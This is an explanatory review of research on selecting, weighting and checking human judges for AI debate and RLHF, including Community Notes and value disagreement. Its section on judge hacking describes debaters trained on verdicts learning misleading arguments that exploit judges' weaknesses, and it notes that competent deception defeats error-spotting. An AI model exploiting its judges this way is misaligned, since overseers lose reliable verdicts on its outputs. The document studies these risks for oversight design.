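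The two groups differed most when a consultant argued against a correct first answer. Mainstream judges kept the right answer in 40 percent of these sessions and sceptics in 61 percent. When the consultant was right, sceptics gave up a wrong answer almost as often as mainstream judges did (72 against 78 percent), so stubbornness alone doesn't explain the difference. People who distrust official advice may be harder for a single AI adviser to mislead, but a statistical test of whether belief mattered more in consultancy than in debate was inconclusive.

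Before hearing any arguments, COVID sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so an organisation that screened them out would have gained almost nothing on these claims. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people with the false general belief started about 35 points behind on average, because the researchers had written the false specific claims to fit that belief. Whether a judge's beliefs matter therefore depends on the claims being judged.

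Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25 on the usual scale, so judges' stated confidence was slightly better than that baseline after debate and worse than it after consultancy.

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from better judges or from practice, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy was similar at the start of both sets of sessions, so the chosen judges probably didn't know more about COVID, but they may have been better at using arguments. The simple comparisons of percentages also seem to treat every session as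 independent, although each judge completed several, which would make those results look more certain than they are. The regression models do account for repeated sessions by the same judge.

GPT-4o did about as well as the human judges when it judged debates on the same claims (69.8 percent), and it reached 78.5 percent when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of individual participants. Carro and colleagues' automated judges also did better than people, probably because their training data included the facts, except when the researchers instructed them to hold a false belief. The experiments use such questions only as stand-ins for harder ones that nobody could score.

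### A model that is usually right

A consultant in these experiments is wrong about half the time by design. A real AI system would usually be right, so judges would have good reason to believe it and would find its occasional errors harder to catch. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and tested whether they could tell when it was wrong.

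In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered three of the four correctly. People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model, significantly less than the 75 percent they would have scored by copying its original answers.

Copying the model would be useless as supervision, though, because it catches no errors. Each of the 192 participants had one chance to catch an error, and 72 ended with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. The overall accuracy implies that participants were right on about 82 percent of the questions that the model had answered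 correctly. They therefore failed to endorse the model's answer about 175 times, and it was wrong in 41 percent of those cases, compared with 25 percent of all cases. Their doubts were informative, but an organisation that treated every doubt as a model error would be wrong more than half the time.

Half the participants also read a short argument for each answer before talking to the model. Their final accuracy was 73 percent, against 69 percent for the others, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. But the participants who read the arguments were less likely to move towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to test this, so it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, seeing both sides helps most when the model is wrong, which is when a supervisor is most needed, and a study that reports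 only overall accuracy could miss the benefit.

The second study gave people much more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers who had reliably completed a small trial task and paid them to answer 48 questions each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, and its reasons. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to research. The group with the list scored 73 percent and the other group 74 percent. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the suggested questions likely to be useful, so the list may have wasted people's time.

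Doing their own research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even to those who were offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's explanation. For example, an AI might translate every word of a sentence correctly except one. A person who looks up five of the correct words will feel reassured, although only the mistranslated word matters.

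Judges who can guess which answer a capable AI system would give may favour that answer from the start, even if they haven't seen the system give it. Recchia and colleagues warn that this could happen when people evaluate whether a system is safe, since they already know that the system is good at most other things. Hiding which debater represents the system's own view would help only if the judge couldn't work it out.

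### Differences between judges

These studies give little evidence about who judges AI arguments well, partly because most of the judges gave few verdicts. Carro and colleagues' participants judged one debate each, so none of them had a track record. Those who started out less confident improved about four points more than the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues' judges averaged 8.8 debates each. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time, their score over so few debates would have a standard deviation of 15 points from luck alone, enough to hide most real differences in skill.

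In Recchia and colleagues' first study, accuracy correlated with scores on a numeracy test (0.25) and a test of logical deduction (0.15), but not significantly with scores on two other reasoning tests. With only four questions per person, even a good predictor would produce a low correlation, so these results neither support nor rule out screening judges with such tests.

The second study is more informative because everyone answered 48 questions. Ten extra people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. Their average was also 73 percent, but their scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The ten scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, while luck alone would produce only about 6 on a test of this length. Among those who saw the AI's answers, the standard deviations were 4 and 6 points, no more than luck would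 explain.

Seeing the AI's answers seems to have moved nearly everyone's score closer to the AI's own. The unaided group was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, so the comparison is rough. Even so, an organisation that wants to find good judges should test them before they see an AI model's answers, which is easy to do. If they see the answers first, the test may mainly measure the AI's ability rather than theirs.

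None of these experiments tested the central part of the 2019 proposal, which would require comparing judges chosen or weighted for past accuracy with ordinary judges. Rahman and colleagues chose judges for engagement and well-explained reasoning, Recchia and colleagues chose them for reliability and cooperation, and Carro and colleagues weighted people by confidence. For a direct test, each judge would need to read perhaps 50 debates with known answers. Researchers could rank the judges by accuracy on half of the debates, then use the other half to compare panels of the top judges with randomly chosen panels. At about 11 minutes a debate, each judge would need roughly nine hours.

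### When a system learns to win a judge's approval

Even a judge who does very well on such a test might fail later. The debaters in the human experiments couldn't learn from the judges' verdicts. But if a developer trains a system on those verdicts, training rewards any argument that wins, so arguments that win because the judge makes a mistake also become more common. Researchers call this judge hacking. It can happen even if the system doesn't understand the judge or intend to deceive.

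Suppose judge A is right on 90 percent of ordinary debates but on only 20 percent of those containing one kind of misleading argument. Judge B is right on 84 percent of ordinary debates and 70 percent of those containing the misleading argument.

| Share of debates with the misleading argument | Accuracy of judge A | Accuracy of judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, before training | 86.5% | 83.3% |
| 80%, after training | 34.0% | 72.8% |

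An organisation that chose between the judges before training would pick judge A. A test of 100 ordinary debates would contain only about five with the misleading argument, too few to make A's weakness obvious. After training, A would be much worse than a coin toss. A judge can therefore start above the threshold at which debate works and end up below it.

The opposing debater provides some protection because it can explain what is wrong with a misleading argument. Training will then favour misleading arguments that still work after a reply, so the protection depends on whether the judge can understand and check the reply. Recchia and colleagues found in their first study that many of the people who caught errors did so by spotting contradictions. They point out that this method would fail against a model that deceives competently or whose false beliefs are consistent with one another.

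Recchia and colleagues report that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, stronger AI consultants made judges less accurate because people agreed with the consultants more. In debates, however, making both sides more persuasive improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical problems, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. None of the experiments with human judges described here trained a system to win its judges' approval, so it remains unknown whether, or how quickly, such training would reduce people's accuracy.

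*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which rhetorical manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it.

A good record therefore has to be recent and include arguments from the current system. An organisation could collect debates in which the wrong side won, establish the correct answers independently, and use these debates as gold questions for other judges. They would be harder and more relevant than randomly chosen debates, but would reveal only weaknesses that somebody had already noticed.

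### Panels that share a weakness

A panel offers good protection if its members make different mistakes. Take the earlier panel of 25 independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, and suppose that some of them always fall for the same misleading argument. On debates that contain it, the majority's accuracy is:

| Judges who fall for the argument | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
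| None | 98% |
| 5 of 25 | 77% |
| 10 of 25 | 13% |
| 15 of 25 | 0% |

The panel fails well before half its members share the weakness, because the 13 correct votes it needs must come from the remaining judges, who also make ordinary mistakes. If debates that exploit this weakness are rare, the panel will still score very well on a standard test. A system trained to win the panel's vote can succeed by finding one argument that fools enough of the judges.

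Carro and colleagues' panels had a similar problem, although nobody had trained the debaters to exploit it. After the debate, the majority was right in 30 of the 36 panels (83 percent) where most members had started with the true general belief, but in only 15 of the 36 (42 percent) where most had started with the false one. Individuals who started with the true belief were right about 70 percent of the time, and those who started with the false one about 44 percent, so voting helped the first kind of panel but not the second. Weighting votes by confidence corrected just one more panel of each kind.

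The same thing happened in panels of copies of one AI model, most of which had been instructed to hold either the true or the false belief. Increasing the panel from three members to seven made no significant difference. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of three that discussed the debate without having to agree, a lone member with the correct answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it 18 percent of the time. But discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven that combined different models with different assigned backgrounds. The experiment varied models and backgrounds together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

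Selection and training can give judges the same weaknesses, for example if they had the same trainer or earned promotion by agreeing with colleagues. Unequal weights can also make a panel easier to persuade, because a system has to convince only one judge if that judge has enough weight to decide every verdict. Randomly assigning judges to debates makes it harder to exploit one person's weakness but doesn't address a weakness that most judges share. An organisation can look for shared weaknesses by showing the debates that misled one group of judges to a group with different training and background. If the second group falls for the same arguments, adding its members to the panel won't help.

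## Choosing judges when people disagree about values

The debate experiments all used questions with a correct answer, so the researchers could tell who had judged well. On a question of value, the ranking of judges depends on whose opinion they should match. Suppose two people judge when an AI system may joke about religion. One agrees with company policy on 90 percent of items and with most of the public on 60 percent. For the other, these figures are reversed. Which of them is the better judge depends on whether the organisation wants to apply its policy or learn what the public thinks.

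### Three accounts of what judges contribute

Coyne calls the possible roles of RLHF judges extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, judges apply the designers' own views to new cases. Under evidence, their verdicts are a reason to believe something about a fact or a community's views, so what the judges know matters. Under authority, a representative group settles the question, so it matters who the judges are. The developer then has reason to comply even if it thinks the group is wrong, much as a government complies with an independent agency it set up.

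Each role leads to a different way of choosing, checking and weighting judges:

| Role | Whom to select | How to check them | Are unequal weights justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Gold questions written by the designers | Yes, for matching the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Known answers, or agreement if there are none | Yes, for accuracy |
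| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who can predict its views | Survey results for the predictors; no agreement test for the sample | For the sample, only to correct its make-up |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Attention and understanding, but not verdicts | Normally no |

Accuracy-based weights and entry tests with known answers are therefore suited mainly to extension and to evidence about a fact. So is the Dawid and Skene model, which assumes that each item has one true answer.

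The wording of the question should also fit the judge's role. "Which best fits company policy?" suits extension, "Would most people find this offensive?" suits gathering evidence about a community, and "Should the system be able to produce this?" suits letting the judge decide. Judges who are told only to prefer "helpful" answers have to guess which of these the developer wants, and Coyne suspects this explains some of the low agreement in RLHF data.

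Developers have used more than one account. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured judges who agreed with them. In a 2022 Anthropic project, crowd workers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the researchers didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as the evidence account, though the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a shared channel, which mixed the researchers' views into the evidence.

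A developer that picks judges because they agree with it, and overrules them when they don't, is using them as an extension of its own judgment. It cannot also treat them as an authority and claim that the public made the decision. Coyne warns that such a claim would seem to shift responsibility for harmful outputs away from the developer, even though the developer had kept control.

### How filtering can erase a minority

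Suppose 100 judges choose between pairs of AI answers. On 80 percent of the pairs, they all prefer the same answer. On the rest, one answer includes a joke about religion, which 70 judges like and 30 dislike. Each judge mistakenly picks the answer they like less 5 percent of the time. The organisation drops any judge who agrees with the majority on fewer than 80 percent of pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Same verdict when a pair is repeated |
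|---|---|---|
| Careful, likes the jokes | 95% | 90% |
| Careful, dislikes the jokes | 77% | 90% |
| Likes the jokes, but guesses 40% of the time | 77% | 65% |

The judges who dislike the jokes agree with the majority on 77 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), so the filter removes all 30 of them once they have judged enough items. It cannot distinguish them from a careless judge because both have the same score.

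Before the filter, 32 percent of the verdicts on the religious pairs went against the joke. After it, only 5 percent do, all of them by mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, the joke's lead in the reward model grows from ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75 points, to ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. An AI system trained on these scores would learn that almost nobody minds the joke. The data would also look better, because agreement between two randomly chosen judges would rise from 84 to about 90 percent.

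Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the failure to take minority preferences into account when ethics requires it. This can happen when a developer wants to know what a population prefers but selects judges by a rule that makes sense only for extension.

Checking judges' consistency on repeated pairs may be a better filter. In the last column of the table, the judges who dislike the jokes are as consistent as the majority, so this check would keep them and catch the careless judge.

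### Unstable preferences

A consistency check assumes that people have settled preferences, but on some items they don't. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 683 pairs of closely matching items in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. The same person had rated both items in each pair, and in 20 percent of the pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

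The PluriHarms dataset, in which people rate how harmful requests are, includes three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 17 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues report a higher overall rate of inconsistency, 36 percent, but that figure includes pairs that differed in meaning, so some of the differences were reasonable.

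The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given very different scores to identical answers. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference. One person, for example, scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people had made up on the spot, such as when a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity could seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like misreadings, and one like a real but unsettled view. These labels are interpretations. The researchers also used the type of content to assign them, which partly explains their finding that trivial content produced non-attitudes.

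To tell instability from principled disagreement, an organisation has to compare judges with themselves as well as with one another.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes when the same item returns later | No settled preference, or carelessness | Count the verdict less or leave it out |
| The verdict changes with the wording or order | A preference made up on the spot, or carelessness | Rewrite the question and ask again |
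| The verdict is steady, and fits the judge's verdicts on related items, but differs from other people's | Principled disagreement, or a different reading of the question | Ask for reasons, and keep the verdict if it answers the right question |

Repeats also show how much of the disagreement on an item is lasting. If two scores from the same judge vary independently around that judge's settled view, then

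variance within judges = average squared difference between repeated scores / 2

Suppose judges' scores have a variance of 400, and the average squared difference between repeat scores by the same judge is 300. Half of that, 150, is the variance within judges. The other 250 of the 400, or 63 percent, comes from lasting differences between people.

Some of those lasting differences may still come from how judges interpret the question. One judge may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "supportive", and both would pass every consistency test. Interviewing a few judges would reveal this.

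Filtering judges by consistency can make the standard for harm stricter, even though the filter sounds neutral. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the judges rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of requests. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so an organisation cannot screen for it in advance. They also say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. Someone who picks the same answer three times out of four may have a weak preference, which is still worth recording.

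### Representative samples and predicted juries

The simplest way to protect minority views is to recruit a representative sample and correct any remaining imbalance with weights. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population but 10 percent of the judges, each member's verdict should have a weight of 2, and everyone else's a weight of 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. These weights depend only on how well each group is represented among the judges, not on how accurately its members judge.

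A representative pool doesn't make every panel representative. If five judges see each item, a panel drawn at random from a representative pool will include nobody from that 20 percent group about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Even when members of the group are present, a majority vote can discard their opinion. Coyne therefore recommends that developers who want to know a community's views record the share of judges on each side instead of a single winner. Where only some people can see a harm, a pool with extra members of small groups is more useful than a proportional one.

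In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting the verdicts of people who aren't on the panel. Their system starts with a dataset of labels from people with known characteristics. A developer decides how many jury seats each kind of person gets. The system repeatedly draws jurors from the dataset to fill those seats, predicts each juror's verdict on a new item, and averages the predictions within each jury. The final verdict is the median of the juries' averages.

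Suppose the system scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, and the developer removes anything above 2. For one comment, it predicts that jurors from the group under attack would give a 3.5 and everyone else would give a 1. If that group has four of the 12 seats on the jury, the average is 1.83 and the comment stays up. If it has six, the average is 2.25 and the comment is removed. The developer therefore has to defend how the seats are allocated, a choice that is hidden in an ordinary majority vote.

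Coyne treats jury learning as an example of the authority account, but the jurors have little authority. The developer decides the jury's makeup, and a model predicts how the jurors would vote on a new item instead of asking them. These predictions could be poor for people who have labelled only a few examples. Later methods build group differences into training. Coyne cites Ramesh and colleagues (2024), who prioritise the groups whose preferences the model has fitted worst. Other methods predict a range of opinions or train a separate reward model for each user. Ghafouri and colleagues object that these methods also assume people have stable preferences to predict.

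### Community Notes

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, introduced the method. The model predicts each rating as

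rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint f_u and the note's viewpoint f_n are positions on a single scale, which the software works out from the ratings alone. The remaining term, i_n, is the support for the note that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. X shows the note publicly if i_n is at least 0.40.

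Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 have a viewpoint of +1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2.

| Note | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Note A has the higher average, but X would show only note B. The value of i_n is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, minus μ, so the larger group doesn't get more weight.

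This calculation leaves out the model's penalties on large values, which matter most when only one side has rated a note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives a penalty of 0.15 on i_n and 0.03 on the viewpoint terms, so explaining support by viewpoint adds a smaller penalty. If all the ratings are 1 and come from people at −1, the model attributes 0.67 of the 0.8 points it has to explain to shared viewpoint and only 0.13 to the note's helpfulness, which is far below the threshold.

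According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses a single viewpoint scale to avoid fitting accidental patterns and expects to add dimensions as its data grow. Until then, the protection covers only the main division among raters. If that division is between left and right, a religious minority with members on both sides gets no particular protection.

#### How contributors earn influence

Under the rules Twitter announced in 2022, new contributors start with a Rating Impact score of zero and may write notes once it reaches five. The score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. Writers can lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their latest five end up with the status "not helpful".

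This rule can discourage the independent judgment that bridging needs. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the rule took effect in autumn 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

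People who want to keep their standing may well behave like this, but the study has no comparison group that wasn't subject to the rule. The company also relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought it that October. A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people were judging notes more fairly, although that makes it harder to explain why minority raters' share of controversial notes fell.

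Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model has allowed for their leniency and viewpoint:

weight = 1 / average squared difference between actual and predicted ratings

A rater whose average squared difference from the model's predictions was 0.04 would get four times the weight of one with 0.16, even if the first always sided with the minority. In a test on a year of ratings, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent and the median error by 28 percent. But it could reward partisanship, because a rater who rejects every note from the other side may be easier to predict than one who checks each note's sources.

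#### Effects and current state

Notes seem to reduce the spread of misleading posts if they appear in time. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that posts received significantly fewer reposts, likes, replies and views once they had a note. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a reduction in reposts of about 50 percent when a note appears within 12 hours, and of less than 10 percent when it appears after about 48 hours. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a 2026 study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which found that notes often come too late for the most viral stage.

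The need for agreement probably causes some of that delay. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) analysed a year of X's data in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* and concluded that the features that make the system credible also limit its effectiveness on polarising subjects. Notes can have side effects too. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that they provoke angrier replies to misleading posts and can draw attention to those posts.

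*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews research showing that people on both sides of American politics trust community notes more than labels that say only that fact-checkers have checked a post. *Community Notes* (2025) reports some evidence that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. But if one side firmly believes something false, an accurate correction may never get enough support.

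Meta decided in 2025 to replace its American fact-checking programme with a system similar to X's Community Notes, and TikTok launched its own version the same year. On X, contributors can now ask an AI system to write a note, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists a report that eight AI bots write half of all notes. When AI writes the notes, volunteers mainly judge them.

An AI developer could use the same model to find answers that opposed groups both accept. X can leave a disputed note hidden, but an AI system has to give its user some response, and people may dispute a refusal too. The method would probably favour cautious answers. That may suit political topics, but it would be a poor way to decide medical facts.

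### Expert judges or an equal say?

Expert judges can weigh consequences that other people don't know about. A pharmacist who reads an AI answer about sleeping pills may recognise a dangerous combination that most people would miss. Experts may also have thought about hard cases before, so they are less likely to make up a preference on the spot.

However, someone can know a lot about drugs without knowing how much risk an adult should be free to take, and an organisation cannot test a claim to superior moral judgment. Experts can also overlook harms to people unlike themselves. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Someone who has lived on disability benefits, for instance, may see ways an AI system's advice could go wrong that a professor of ethics misses.

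The argument for giving everyone an equal say is that when reasonable people still disagree after learning the facts, nobody has a special claim to decide for the rest. Coyne adds that leaving such decisions to a few developers risks elitism and paternalism. A randomly chosen, representative panel has a better claim than the developers do, and some philosophers would choose legislators the same way.

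Ordinary RLHF workers are not such a panel, because they weren't drawn at random from the public. Even a proper panel can treat a minority unfairly. People can more easily accept losing a vote if they win others, but the 30 judges who dislike religious jokes would lose every time the subject came up. A majority might also prefer that an AI system withhold a fact. Coyne, for example, would let the public decide whether the system should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer.

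Developers also have a claim to a say in how their systems behave, because their reputation depends on how the systems talk and somebody has to remain responsible for the harm the systems do. This is a good reason to let a company choose its system's tone, but a much weaker reason to let it decide political questions for millions of users.

For most items that mix facts and values, it is sensible to have experts judge the facts and a representative panel judge the values. Pharmacists could estimate how often a combination of drugs causes serious harm, with more weight given to those whose past estimates were accurate. The panel would see that estimate and decide, with equal votes, whether the AI system should answer, warn or refuse. Someone still has to decide which part of a question is factual and how much safety should count against helpfulness. Coyne acknowledges that this raises the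 same problem of choosing who judges, because the developer could decide alone, consult people who know more, or leave the decision to a panel.
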